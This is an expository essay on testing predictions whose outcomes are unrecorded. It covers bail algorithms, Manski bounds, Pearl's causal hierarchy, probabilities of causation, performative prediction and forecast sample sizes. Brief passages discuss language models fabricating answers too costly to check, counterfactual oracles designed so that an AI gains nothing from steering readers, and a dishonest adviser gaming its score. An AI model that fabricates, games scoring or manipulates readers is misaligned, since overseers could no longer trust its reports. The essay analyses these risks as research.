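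*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) analyzes the records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Its algorithm predicted that, of the 1% of defendants it rated riskiest, 62.6% would fail to appear in court. Judges released 48.5% of this group, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear, so the prediction was somewhat high for them. The other 51.5% were not released, so they have no recorded outcome to compare with the prediction.

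### Bounds from incomplete records

Incomplete records still exclude some answers. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, derives what they imply when we assume nothing about the missing outcomes. Let $S=1$ if someone recorded the outcome and $S=0$ if not. The true rate then satisfies

$$\Pr(Y=1\mid S=1)\Pr(S=1)\;\le\;\Pr(Y=1)\;\le\;\Pr(Y=1\mid S=1)\Pr(S=1)+\Pr(S=0).$$

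The lower bound is the rate if none of the missing cases had the outcome, and the upper bound is the rate if all of them did, so the gap between the bounds equals the share of cases that are missing. In New York's riskiest 1%, about 27% of defendants were released and failed to appear. If judges had released everyone in this group, the rate would have been between 27% and 79%. The algorithm's prediction of 62.6% falls inside this range, but so would a prediction of 35% or 75%. The records can refute only predictions outside the range, such as 85%. In the scan example nobody has a biopsy, so the bounds are 0 and 100% and the records can't refute any prediction.

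Researchers often get a single number by assuming that outcomes are missing at random. In the bail example, this means assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded characteristics. Manski points out that the data can never refute this assumption, because they contain nothing about the missing outcomes. It may still be false, since judges see defendants in court and may respond to things that never enter the files. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger.

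*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) finds a similar trade-off in assessing whether an algorithm could improve on human decisions. If the decision-maker has information that the algorithm lacks, the data generally give only a range of possible answers. A single answer requires that outcomes be missing at random and that every kind of case have some chance of being recorded.

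Experts can also estimate the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) concerns forecasts of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery outcomes are observed. It applies standard measures of accuracy to the patients whose outcomes are certain and uses experts' guesses for the rest. Those guesses may be wrong, so a program that agrees with them may be wrong too.

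### What random assignment can recover

Choosing people for biopsy at random makes the missing-at-random assumption true by design, so the rate of disease among those who have a biopsy estimates the rate among everyone with a positive scan. This works only if the people chosen agree to the biopsy. If one in ten refuses, the rate can again only be bounded, within a range 10 percentage points wide. Manski adds that applying the results of a random experiment to a population it didn't study requires a further assumption.

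Which judge hears a case often depends on who is working that day, although courts do not release defendants at random. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* starts its method with a hypothetical judge who receives cases as if at random and releases nearly everyone. If this judge released 98% of defendants, the bounds would be only 2 percentage points apart, and they would apply to defendants in general because the judge's cases would be typical.

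Kleinberg and colleagues compare lenient and strict judges. Relative to the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter judges jailed an additional 13.0% of defendants and reduced failures to appear by 18.7%. The stricter judges could have achieved the same reduction with an increase in jailing of only 6.3 percentage points if they had jailed people in order of predicted risk. This comparison considers only which additional people to jail, and their behaviour is on record because lenient judges released people like them.

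Evaluating a policy that also releases people whom judges had jailed requires outcomes that nobody recorded. Kleinberg and colleagues imputed these outcomes from similar defendants who had been released, and estimated that the algorithm could reduce failures to appear by 24.7% without jailing more people. They acknowledge that this relies on a strong assumption about what judges can see, but they found similar results under fairly extreme departures from it.

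*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges either release a defendant without a deposit or demand cash bail. In randomly selected hearings, the judge received a recommendation from a risk-scoring program. Judges make a mistake if they release someone without a deposit who then misbehaves, or demand cash from someone who would have behaved well without it. Court records show the mistaken releases but not the mistaken demands for cash, so nobody can calculate the total error rate.

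The experiment can still show how much the program changed that rate. Because hearings were randomly selected for the program, those with and without it contain, apart from chance, the same share of people who would behave well if released. Suppose judges correctly released 57% of all defendants without the program and 60% with it. Then the share from whom they mistakenly demanded cash must be 3 percentage points lower with the program, whether that share fell from 13% to 10% or from 23% to 20%. Adding the change in mistaken releases, which the court recorded, gives the change in the total share of mistaken decisions. This works only if the program affects defendants solely through the judge's decision, and would fail if defendants heard the recommendation and behaved differently because of it.

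Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not significantly improve judges' decisions. The data can only bound how well the program would have done without a judge. As D'Amour explains, the uncertainty comes from cases where the program would have released someone without a deposit but the judge demanded cash. These cases made up 9.4% of hearings in which the judge did not see the program's recommendation. If both kinds of mistake count equally, each case is a mistake by either the judge or the program. A comparison based only on hearings without the recommendation would therefore leave a range of 18.8 percentage points, which data from the other hearings can narrow. Even with this uncertainty, the program did significantly worse than judges on failures to appear and on new violent crimes.

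### Facts that cost too much to check

Some facts are missing from the record only because checking them takes too many resources. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, study language models whose supervisor sees only the text of an answer and has the resources to check only some claims. They call a model epistemically honest if it gives the correct answer when a question has a verifiable one, and declines to answer otherwise, each with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. This definition compares answers with the world rather than with the model's beliefs, so it is closer to truthfulness than to honesty in the sense used here.

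Their first theorem concerns questions like "What did Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" Suppose the study exists in one world, and there is no such researcher in another. A model whose answer depends only on the question gives each response with the same probability in both worlds. To be epistemically honest in both, it would have to give the study's conclusion with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ because of the first world, and decline to answer with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ because of the second. These probabilities add up to more than 1 whenever $\varepsilon<1/2$, so no such model can be epistemically honest in both worlds.

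The proof is correct, but the result follows almost entirely from the definitions. The theorem keeps the model fixed while the world changes, but a real model learns from data produced in its own world, so if the study exists, its training data may include it. The theorem shows that no single model of this kind can be right in both worlds, but it does not settle whether a particular model can be right in ours.

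The second theorem allows the model to consult documents, from which it could learn which world it is in. The supervisor has a verification budget $B$ for each answer. If checking an answer takes no more than $B$, the supervisor learns whether it is right. Otherwise the supervisor sees only the question and the answer. Suppose a plausible invented answer would take more than $B$ to check in either world. The supervisor then sees the same thing and gives the same reward in both, so training changes the model in the same way. Mason and Anand conclude that no learning method that relies on this reward can teach the model to give the answer in one world and decline in the other. This is the earlier argument about two worlds, with a check that exceeds the budget in place of a missing record.

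Mason and Anand's computer-checked proof covers the claim that the changes to the model are equal. The further step to equal behaviour is informal and does not hold in general. A model could learn from questions that are easy to check to decline when its documents contain no answer, and then apply this to questions that are hard to check. Mason and Anand call the theorems conditional on their definitions, and treat whether those definitions describe real systems as a separate question.

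Adding more judges does not help if each one reads only the previous judge's verdict. The result does not cover a judge who returns to the original answer and examines its sources, or a supervisor who skips most checks and uses the saved resources for a few thorough checks of randomly chosen answers. Like the hospital with its twenty biopsies, this supervisor would learn how often such answers are false.

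Mason and Anand also ran experiments, in which the budget was the share of answers that received a full check. They gave 200 questions to four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Half had known answers, and the rest had none because they concerned invented people, fabricated citations or future events.

The measure for each warning sign was its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen good case above a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The models' stated confidence had an AUC between 0.28 and 0.36, so the models tended to be more confident when they were wrong. A supervisor who knew this could reverse the ranking and get an AUC between 0.64 and 0.72. The text of the answers was therefore informative about these models, although developers could train a model to express any level of confidence.

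Token entropy did better. It measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the possible next tokens:

$$H_t=-\sum_v p_v^{(t)}\log p_v^{(t)},$$

where $p_v^{(t)}$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. Entropy is low when the model strongly favours one token. Across the four models it had an AUC of 0.757 for separating questions with answers from questions without them, and no feature of the text exceeded 0.70. In five other models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.88.

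Without any checks, 75.8% of the responses were acceptable. When the supervisor checked the 30% that looked most suspicious, this rose to 87.6% if they were chosen by length and 90.2% if they were chosen by entropy. The two methods differed by only 2.6 percentage points, so most of the improvement came from checking at all.

Entropy failed as a warning sign for invented citations because it flagged real ones more often. A model can fluently produce a plausible author and year, so invented citations had low entropy, while the details of real ones had higher entropy. Looking up whether the cited sources existed solved this, and combining the two methods raised the result to 91.8%. The paper is also inconsistent about other kinds of fabrication. It reports that they have higher entropy than true answers in one part and lower entropy in another.

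The AUC of 0.757 depends on ground truth, because the researchers wrote the questions and knew which ones had answers. Relying on entropy where nobody can check the answers means assuming that the same relationship holds there, and it did not hold for citations.

### Empirical adequacy and truth

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen distinguished between empirically adequate theories and true ones, which helps to explain what a pass in OI means. A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things and events is true. To be true, it must also be right about what nobody can observe. A theory of electrons could predict every instrument reading correctly even if there were no electrons. Van Fraassen's position, constructive empiricism, is that science aims only at empirical adequacy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's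 *Constructive Empiricism*, accepting a theory on this view requires believing only that it is empirically adequate.

OI is closer to empirical adequacy than to truth. Dwork and colleagues describe a predictor that satisfies OI as a model of Nature that observational data alone cannot falsify. But OI is weaker than empirical adequacy, which covers everything observable, whether or not anyone observes it. The moons of Jupiter are observable because we would see them if we were close enough. Likewise, if the disease in the scan example is a tumour that a surgeon could see, it is observable even if nobody operates. In world $P$, the report that 50% of people with positive scans are ill is therefore not empirically adequate, yet it passes every test on the scans.

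In a related objection to van Fraassen, Gideon Rosen argued that current evidence does not favour the hypothesis that a theory fits all observable phenomena over the hypothesis that it fits everything observed so far. OI is closer to the second, weaker hypothesis, although it also covers new cases from the same population.

Scientific realists reply that we can have good reason to believe in things we never observe. Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Van Fraassen answered that scientists discard theories that don't fit the observable facts, so the theories that remain would be successful whether or not they were true.

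Ian Hacking described a machine that makes grids of the same shape in smaller and smaller sizes, until they are too small to see. Microscopes that work on unrelated physical principles all show the expected shape, and Hacking considered it unreasonable to call this a coincidence. Van Fraassen replied that this argument assumes such agreement must have a true explanation.

A realist could defend a claim about the scans in a similar way. If physics explains why tumours show up on the scanner, and biopsies in other hospitals have confirmed its results, we have good reason to trust it here. But this reason does not come from the hospital's own scans, which are the same in both worlds. It is an assumption about which worlds are plausible, like the assumption that the scanner detects 90% of ill people. Realists and constructive empiricists disagree about how far a good explanation can justify such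 an assumption, and OI cannot settle that disagreement. The argument about two worlds also does not make it irrational to believe an unrecorded claim. Van Fraassen himself allows that a person can rationally believe more than the evidence establishes.

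## Can claims about what would have happened be tested?

A randomised experiment can test a claim about what would have happened to a group of people on average. For a single person, it usually gives only a range of probabilities, which sometimes runs from 0 to 1.

### Potential outcomes

Statisticians often express such claims in terms of potential outcomes. For each patient, $Y_1$ is the outcome they would have with a treatment and $Y_0$ is the outcome they would have without it, where 1 means recovery and 0 means no recovery. The treatment's effect on the patient is $Y_1-Y_0$, which is 1 if the treatment makes them recover, −1 if it prevents their recovery and 0 if it makes no difference.

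Nobody can observe the same patient's outcome both with and without a treatment. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. One of his examples is a fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. A test at the end of the year gives the pupil's score under the new programme, but nobody can learn what the same pupil would have scored under the standard one.

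The solution that Holland calls "scientific" is to assume that something stays the same. When we flick a switch and the light comes on, we assume that the light would otherwise have stayed off, so we conclude that the switch turned it on. We would be less confident if the light had already been going on and off by itself. A laboratory can test a piece of equipment without the treatment and then with it, provided that the timing makes no difference and the first test doesn't affect the second. Careful work can make such assumptions convincing, but Holland regards them as untestable.

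His "statistical" solution gives up on the individual. The average effect is

$$E[Y_1-Y_0]=E[Y_1]-E[Y_0],$$

and different people can supply the two averages on the right. If a coin toss decides who receives the treatment, the treated patients are typical of everyone apart from chance, and so are the untreated ones.

### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The first is association, such as how often treated patients recover. The second is intervention, such as how many patients would recover if we gave everyone the treatment, which Pearl writes as $P(Y\mid do(T=1))$. Here $Y$ is recovery, $T=1$ means that a patient receives the treatment, and $do$ means that we assign the treatment ourselves instead of observing who gets it. The third level is counterfactual and concerns people whose outcomes we already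 know, such as whether a patient who died untreated would have lived with the treatment.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented example in which the levels seem to support different conclusions about a drug. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. The drug helps these patients and harms the rest. Most resistant patients also have high blood pressure, and doctors mostly prescribe the drug to people with that symptom. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. If doctors gave it to everyone, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if they gave it to no one. Of the patients who died without the drug, only about 2% would have survived with it, so the doctors had withheld it from the right people.

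We can calculate the 2% only because the example specifies how every patient responds. No experiment could measure it directly, since nobody can revive the dead patients and treat them. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) places counterfactuals at the top of the hierarchy because a model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about interventions and associations. It also explains that experiments alone cannot answer questions about what would have happened.

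### One trial in two worlds

Suppose a trial assigns 500 patients to a treatment and 500 to no treatment, and 250 recover in each group. At least two worlds fit this result:

| World | Share of patients | With treatment | Without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | half | recover | recover |
| A | half | do not recover | do not recover |
| B | half | recover | do not recover |
| B | half | do not recover | recover |

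In world A the treatment has no effect, while in world B it saves half the patients and prevents the other half from recovering. The claim "this patient recovered because of the treatment" is therefore false of all 250 treated patients who recovered in A and true of all 250 in B. The trial data have the same distribution in both worlds, so by the argument of the previous section no distinguisher can tell the worlds apart, however many patients enrol.

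*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) restates Pearl's levels in terms of marginal, joint and individualised potential outcomes. In these terms, the trial reveals the marginal distributions, meaning how often $Y_1$ equals 1 and how often $Y_0$ equals 1. But the claim about the patient depends on the joint distribution, meaning how often each combination of $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ occurs in the same person.

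### The causal hierarchy theorem

The two worlds adapt an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, who prove that such cases are typical. They represent a world by a structural causal model, a set of equations that determine each variable from other variables and unobserved background factors. For a given model, the counterfactual level "collapses" to the interventional level if every model that agrees with it about all interventions also agrees about all counterfactuals. Experiments could then settle every counterfactual question.

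The causal hierarchy theorem states that the levels almost never collapse. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models has zero probability of having a collapse. For the step from interventions to counterfactuals, the proof takes two settings of the background factors that produce different potential outcomes. It then swaps these outcomes with a small probability, so that every experiment gives the same results as before but some joint probability changes.

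Experiments can still sometimes settle what would have happened. If a lamp is on exactly when its switch is on, we can learn everything by experimenting with the switch, including whether the lamp would have been off a minute ago had the switch been off. Models drawn at random may be a poor guide to devices designed to be predictable. According to *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), all three levels have the same form for language models when we condition only on the root variable, which matters for rerunning a model on altered inputs.

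The theorem also concerns whole levels, so it does not imply that every counterfactual claim is untestable. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that lower-level data can support conclusions about a higher level if researchers add assumptions about the mechanisms. Even without them, a trial can limit the possible answers.

### Bounds on the probability of necessity

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, work out these limits for several counterfactual quantities. The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that a treated patient who recovered would not have recovered without the treatment:

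$$\mathrm{PN}=P(Y_0=0\mid T=1,\,Y=1).$$

Let $r_1$ be the recovery rate with treatment in a randomised trial and $r_0$ the rate without it. Then

$$\frac{\max(0,\,r_1-r_0)}{r_1}\;\le\;\mathrm{PN}\;\le\;\frac{\min(r_1,\,1-r_0)}{r_1}.$$

When both rates are 50%, the bounds are 0 and 1, and worlds A and B lie at the two ends. The bounds are sharp, meaning nobody can narrow them without more data or stronger assumptions.

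Other trials are much more informative. Suppose 900 of 1,000 treated patients recover, but only 200 of 1,000 untreated patients do. The groups are alike apart from chance, so about 200 of the treated patients would have recovered without treatment. If all 200 are among the 900 who recovered, the treatment made the difference for the other 700, or 78% of the 900. Up to 100 of the 200 could instead be among the 100 treated patients who did not recover. At least 100 of the 900 would therefore have recovered anyway, so the treatment made the difference for at most 800, or 89%. The trial shows that a report is false if it gives a 50% probability that the treatment made the difference for a patient who recovered, but it does not rule out a report of 80% or 88%.

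Monotonicity is the assumption that the treatment never prevents a recovery. Everyone who would recover without the treatment would also recover with it, so all 200 are among the 900 and PN equals its lower bound of 78%. In the trial with equal recovery rates, monotonicity makes PN zero and rules out world B. We cannot test the assumption with that trial, although a trial in which treated patients recovered less often than untreated ones would refute it.

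Claims about what would have happened can sometimes be tested with records from outside the trial. Suppose the patients in world B who choose for themselves all pick the option that suits them, and all recover. If monotonicity held, the treatment would never do harm, and no way of choosing could beat treating everyone, which gives a recovery rate of 50%. Monotonicity must therefore be false. Tian and Pearl turn this reasoning into a general test.

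Combining trial data with data from outside the trial can also tighten the bounds on PN greatly. In an invented lawsuit, a man has died after taking a drug. In a trial, 16 in 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it. On these figures alone, the drug might be responsible for as few as 12.5% of the deaths among those who took it. Outside the trial, half of all patients choose to take the drug. Of these, 2 in 1,000 die, compared with 28 in 1,000 of the rest.

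According to the trial, 14 in every 1,000 people would die if nobody took the drug. Non-users are half the population, and 28 in every 1,000 of them die, which already accounts for all 14 of those deaths. So every user who died would have lived without the drug, and PN is exactly 1.

Tian and Pearl acknowledge that they contrived the numbers, and a small change in them would undo the result. If the trial's death rate without the drug had been 15 in 1,000 instead of 14, the bounds would run from 0 to 1 again. A real court would need very large samples and would have to be sure that the trial's participants came from the same population as the users.

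Courts have often asked instead whether an exposure more than doubled the risk of harm. When the exposure raises the risk, the lower bound on PN is $1-r_0/r_1$, so a doubled risk guarantees a PN of at least one half if exposed and unexposed people do not otherwise differ. But PN can be that high without a doubled risk. In world B, PN is 1 even though the treatment leaves the recovery rate unchanged. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses partial knowledge of the causal structure to exclude some joint distributions, which narrows the bounds.

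### Dawid's case against counterfactuals

Philip Dawid, who had proposed calibration as a standard for forecasters, argued in 2000 that statisticians should avoid counterfactuals altogether. His example was aspirin. Someone with a headache who asks whether aspirin will help needs only the probability of relief with aspirin and the probability without it. If the person takes aspirin and the headache goes away, asking whether the aspirin was the reason means comparing what happened with what would have happened to the same person on that occasion without it. Dawid objected that nobody can observe both outcomes or check assumptions about the pair, even though the conclusions may depend on those assumptions.

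He appealed to a principle he called Jeffreys's law, which holds that models no observation can tell apart should lead to the same conclusions. Worlds A and B violate this principle, and so do some averages that seem unproblematic. Suppose half of patients live two years and half live four, with or without treatment. The average difference that treatment makes is zero however each patient's treated and untreated survival times are paired. The average ratio of treated to untreated survival depends on that pairing, which can't be observed. It is 1 if everyone lives equally long either way, and 1.25 if treatment doubles survival for half the patients and halves it for the others.

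Dawid also found it fatalistic to suppose that each patient carries a fixed response to every treatment. Perhaps recovery is a matter of chance until it happens, and there is no fact about what an untreated patient would have done. *The Logic of Counterfactuals and the Epistemology of Causal Inference* (2024) connects this to an older philosophical dispute over the conditional excluded middle, the principle that either the patient would have recovered without the treatment or would not have. Robert Stalnaker accepted it in 1968 and David Lewis criticised it in 1973. If Lewis was right, the trial with equal recovery rates also fits a third world, in which neither statement is true of anyone.

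In *Comment*, a reply in the same journal issue, Pearl argues that counterfactuals are as empirical as the laws of physics. Ohm's law gives the voltage there would have been across a resistor at a current nobody applied, and physicists test the law without measuring two currents at once. Pearl adds that some assumptions about counterfactuals, such as monotonicity, have consequences that data can refute.

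He also argues against Dawid that wrong assumptions do no harm if the conclusion has no practical consequences, and that if it does have consequences, we can test the assumptions by seeing how decisions based on it turn out. For example, the question about the past headache becomes a prediction that aspirin will help the same person next time, which researchers can check by giving people aspirin on some occasions and not on others.

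Such an experiment would separate worlds A and B if each patient always responded in the same way. Those who recovered with treatment would recover without it next time in A, but not in B. If their responses changed at random between illnesses, half would recover next time in either world. The experiment therefore tests a claim about the next illness, and the result applies to the last one only if the patient has stayed the same. This assumption of stability is much like Holland's assumption about laboratory equipment, and Pearl says it can be tested in principle. No second attempt is possible after a death or a one-off decision.

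The dilemma also leaves out decisions that produce no evidence of whether they were right. When a court orders a drug company to compensate a widow, the judgment has large practical consequences, but no later event shows whether her husband would have lived without the drug. Dawid is right that data alone cannot settle such a claim, but the claim can still be meaningful and the bounds on its probability useful.

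Pearl objects more broadly that Dawid would restrict the language of science when restricting its conclusions would be enough. Mathematicians, by comparison, avoid dividing by zero without banning division. James Robins and Sander Greenland objected in the same issue that Dawid had focused too narrowly on randomised experiments in which everyone follows their assigned treatment.

Shpitser (2022), commenting on a later paper by Dawid, notes that Dawid's decision-theoretic approach uses graphs and interventions but avoids mentioning counterfactual quantities. The disagreement continues in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), which calls a proposal by Pearl and others for choosing individual treatments "dangerously misguided" and defends traditional decision theory. The trial with equal recovery rates shows why this matters. A doctor who cares only about how many patients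 recover has no reason to distinguish A from B, but one who thinks it worse to harm a patient than to fail to save one would want to know which world it is.

### Average effects within groups

Many programs now estimate how much a treatment would help each patient, and their developers can test these estimates on trial data. Suppose a fair coin assigned the treatment. Give each treated patient who recovered a score of 2, each untreated patient who recovered a score of −2, and everyone else 0. Within any group, half the patients received the treatment, so the average score is

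$$\tfrac12\cdot 2r_1-\tfrac12\cdot 2r_0=r_1-r_0,$$

which is the average effect in that group, apart from chance. The score is useless as a measure of the individual patient's effect, but it gives the test a recorded quantity to compare with the estimates.

Multiaccuracy and calibration then apply to average effects instead of average outcomes. For example, if a calibrated program predicts an effect of 0.4 for some patients, the treatment raises their recovery rate by about 40 percentage points. Both guarantees require random assignment, or a good reason to think that the treated and untreated patients in each group are comparable. They also require that one patient's treatment does not affect another's recovery, and they apply to new patients only if those patients resemble the trial's participants.

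Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, give a simple example that shows why the choice of groups matters. In medical terms, let $x$ be 1 for patients with some blood marker and −1 for the others, and let $\hat y$ be 1 for treatment and −1 for none. The probability of recovery is

$$p^*(x,\hat y)=\tfrac12+\beta x\hat y.$$

With $\beta=0.2$, treatment raises recovery from 30% to 70% among patients with the marker and lowers it from 70% to 30% among the rest. If half the patients have the marker, recovery in the whole trial is 50% with or without treatment. An estimate of zero effect for everyone passes a test on the whole trial but is off by 0.4 in each marker group. Kim and Perdomo show that ordinary logistic regression produces this error if the model has no term for the combination of marker and treatment.

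The marker also rules out world A, because the treatment must help at least 40% of patients with the marker. PN for the whole trial is therefore at least 0.4. But the corrected estimates of 0.4 and −0.4 still don't determine how the treatment affects each patient. Among patients with the marker, the treatment might help 40% and not affect the rest, or help 70% and harm 30%.

In *Causal modelling without counterfactuals and individualised effects*, Höltgen and Williamson (2024) build this restriction into their method. They treat causal inference as predicting outcomes under each treatment in a finite population, so that every assumption is testable. The method preserves most of what a hospital needs to choose a policy, but it excludes the claim about a single recovered patient.

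### Predictions that change their own outcomes

Kim and Perdomo devised their example for a wider problem, which is that a prediction can change the outcome. Schools, for instance, use early-warning systems to find pupils who are unlikely to graduate, and then give those pupils extra help. If the help works, the pupils graduate and the warnings look wrong. Other predictions cause the outcome they predict.

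Suppose that 80% of a group of patients survive with intensive care and 10% survive without it, and that doctors provide it only when a program puts the chance of survival above 50%. If the program predicts 0.8, the patients get intensive care and 80% survive. If it predicts 0.1, they don't get it and 10% survive. Both predictions match the outcomes that follow them, so both pass an OI test on the hospital's records. The prediction of 0.1 even has the better Brier score (0.09 against 0.16, where lower is better), although it leads to more deaths, because an outcome that occurs 90% of the time is easier to predict than one that occurs 80% of the time.

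Kim and Perdomo make the decision part of what the predictor must model. Their predictor $\tilde p(x,\hat y)$ gives a separate probability of the outcome for each case $x$ and each possible decision $\hat y$. Let $\mathcal H$ be a class of decision rules $h$, such as "treat everyone over sixty", and $\mathcal L$ a class of loss functions, each of which assigns a cost to a case, a decision and an outcome. The predictor satisfies performative OI if, for every $h$ in $\mathcal H$ and every $\ell$ in $\mathcal L$,

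$$\left|\,\mathbb E_{y^*\sim p^*(x,h(x))}\big[\ell(x,h(x),y^*)\big]-\mathbb E_{\tilde y\sim\tilde p(x,h(x))}\big[\ell(x,h(x),\tilde y)\big]\right|\le\varepsilon .$$

The averages also run over the population of cases. The left-hand term is the average cost if we followed the rule in the real world, and the right-hand term is the cost the predictor's model implies.

Suppose $\mathcal H$ contains "treat everyone" and "treat no one", and $\mathcal L$ contains a loss that counts recoveries in a group. Then this condition limits the error in the predicted average effect of treatment on the group to $2\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is again the group's share of the population.

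A self-fulfilling forecast can still pass if $\mathcal H$ is too small. Suppose the program predicts a survival probability of 0.1 without intensive care and 0.05 with it. It recommends withholding care, and the prediction of 0.1 comes true. If "withhold care" is the only rule in $\mathcal H$, the program satisfies performative OI perfectly, because the condition doesn't test the prediction of 0.05. Adding the rule "give everyone intensive care" makes the program fail, since 80% of patients would survive under that rule instead of the predicted 5%.

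Kim and Perdomo add a similar condition for the rules that the predictor itself recommends. A predictor that meets both conditions recommends rules whose loss is at most $2\varepsilon$ higher than that of the best rule in $\mathcal H$, for every loss function in $\mathcal L$. The fatal program also meets this standard when $\mathcal H$ contains only "withhold care", because $\mathcal H$ then contains no better rule.

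Testing a wider class of rules requires data on decisions that the hospital does not normally make. Kim and Perdomo obtain this data from a trial that assigns each patient a decision at random. Outcomes from this one trial are enough to audit every rule in the class without putting each one into practice. As with ordinary OI, the size of the predictor need not depend on how complicated Nature is. The theory assumes that a decision affects the person's outcome but not who turns up or what their file contains, so it does not cover applicants who change their files to get a better decision.

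### Counterfactual oracles

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed another way to deal with self-fulfilling forecasts. In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. A random event occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and the hidden answer is scored once the outcome is known. When people read the answer, the oracle gets the same fixed reward whatever it said. Armstrong called this a counterfactual oracle because it predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction.

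With a proper scoring rule, the oracle gets its best expected score by giving the probability of the outcome in the cases where its answer stays hidden. Suppose that doctors who see no forecast give every patient intensive care, and 80% of those patients survive. A survival forecast of 0.8 then has an expected Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. A forecast of 0.1, which could be fatal if doctors saw it and withheld care, has an expected score of 0.65. The oracle cannot improve its score by persuading doctors to withhold care, because answers that doctors see are not scored.

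The oracle's answers can be wrong about the world in which people read them. Suppose engineers ask whether a dam will burst, and it would burst without a warning. The oracle should answer that it will. The engineers read this and repair the dam, which then holds. The answer was about what would happen without a warning, so the dam holding does not refute it.

This design is a randomised trial in which reading the answer is the treatment. The hidden cases are typical of all cases, so they can test the oracle's forecasts on average, but they can't show what would have happened to this particular dam. If the event hides 1% of answers, 1,000 questions give the test only about ten outcomes. The event must also be independent of the question, and a hidden answer must have no other way to affect the outcome. Even then, the design only removes a reward for steering readers, and a trained system might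 have developed other reasons to steer them.

### Forecasts for actions never taken

Advisers who forecast the result of each available option face a related problem. Once someone chooses an option, the forecasts for the others cannot be compared with actual results.

Suppose a committee picks whichever of two plans its adviser says is more likely to succeed. The adviser knows that plan A would succeed with probability 0.7 and plan B with probability 0.05, and wants a low Brier score on the plan that the committee adopts. An honest adviser reports both numbers, the committee picks A, and the expected score is 0.21. A dishonest adviser reports 0.05 for B but 0 for A, so the committee picks B, which will almost certainly fail, and the expected score is 0.0475. Over many such decisions, the dishonest adviser builds an excellent record because every forecast with an outcome is accurate.

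The committee can remove this incentive by sometimes choosing at random. Let $q_a>0$ be the probability that it adopts plan $a$, and divide the score by $q_a$ whenever it does so. The expected contribution of plan $a$ to the adviser's total is then

$$q_a\cdot\frac{1}{q_a}\,\mathbb E\big[(p_a-o_a)^2\big]=\mathbb E\big[(p_a-o_a)^2\big],$$

where $p_a$ is the forecast for the plan and $o_a$ is the outcome it would have. The committee's preferences cancel out. In the example, honest forecasts have an expected total of 0.2575 and the dishonest ones 0.7475, so lying about plan A no longer pays.

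Choosing at random means the committee must sometimes adopt a plan it believes is bad. If it does so only 1% of the time, each of those outcomes must be weighted by 100, which makes the scores very noisy. A country deciding whether to go to war will not choose at random, and it decides only once, so nobody can check the forecast for the option it rejected without assuming that some other case was similar enough.

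## Can a forecast be tested before its date arrives?

A forecast for 2056 can be tested in 2056, when people can record whether the event happened. No later event can settle a claim about what would otherwise have happened to a patient who died. But anyone deciding today whether to rely on the forecast doesn't have the 2056 record. Worlds with very different futures can have identical records so far, so no test on those records can distinguish them.

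Delay is only one obstacle to testing a forecast. Even after the date has passed, there may be too few independent cases to check a probability. The process that produces the events may also change, in which case a good record in one period is weak evidence of accuracy in the next.

### How many outcomes a test needs

Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of many unrelated events, and the true rate is 2%. We want a test that rejects a correct forecast at most 5% of the time and detects this error 80% of the time. By the usual normal approximation, the number of resolved questions we need is

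$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.01\times0.99}+0.842\sqrt{0.02\times0.98}}{0.02-0.01}\right)^2\approx 792 .$$

The first term in the numerator allows for chance pushing the observed rate above 1% when the forecast is right, and the second allows for chance pulling it below 2% when the forecast is wrong. With about 800 questions, we would expect 8 events at the forecast rate of 1% and 16 at the true rate of 2%. Larger errors near the middle of the scale are much easier to detect. If a forecaster says 50% and the true rate is 70%, 37 questions are enough.

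We could ask 800 thirty-year questions today and have all the answers in 2056, but the answers would have to be independent, and a single war or pandemic can decide many of them at once. If each pair of outcomes had a correlation $\rho$ of only 0.01, the 800 questions would tell us as much about the rate as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}=\frac{800}{1+799\times0.01}\approx 89$$

independent ones. No number of such questions would be worth more than 100.

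For a risk to the whole world, we have to count years instead. Suppose a forecast puts the chance of nuclear war at 1% a year. If so, the probability of thirty years without a war is $0.99^{30}$, or 74%. If the true risk is 2% a year, the probability is still 55%. Thirty peaceful years therefore favour the lower figure by a factor of only 1.36. Data from 800 years would be useful only if the risk stayed constant throughout. A forecast of an event that can occur only once, on a fixed date, is even harder to test, because the event's failure to occur favours a forecast of 1% over one of 2% by a factor of only 1.01.

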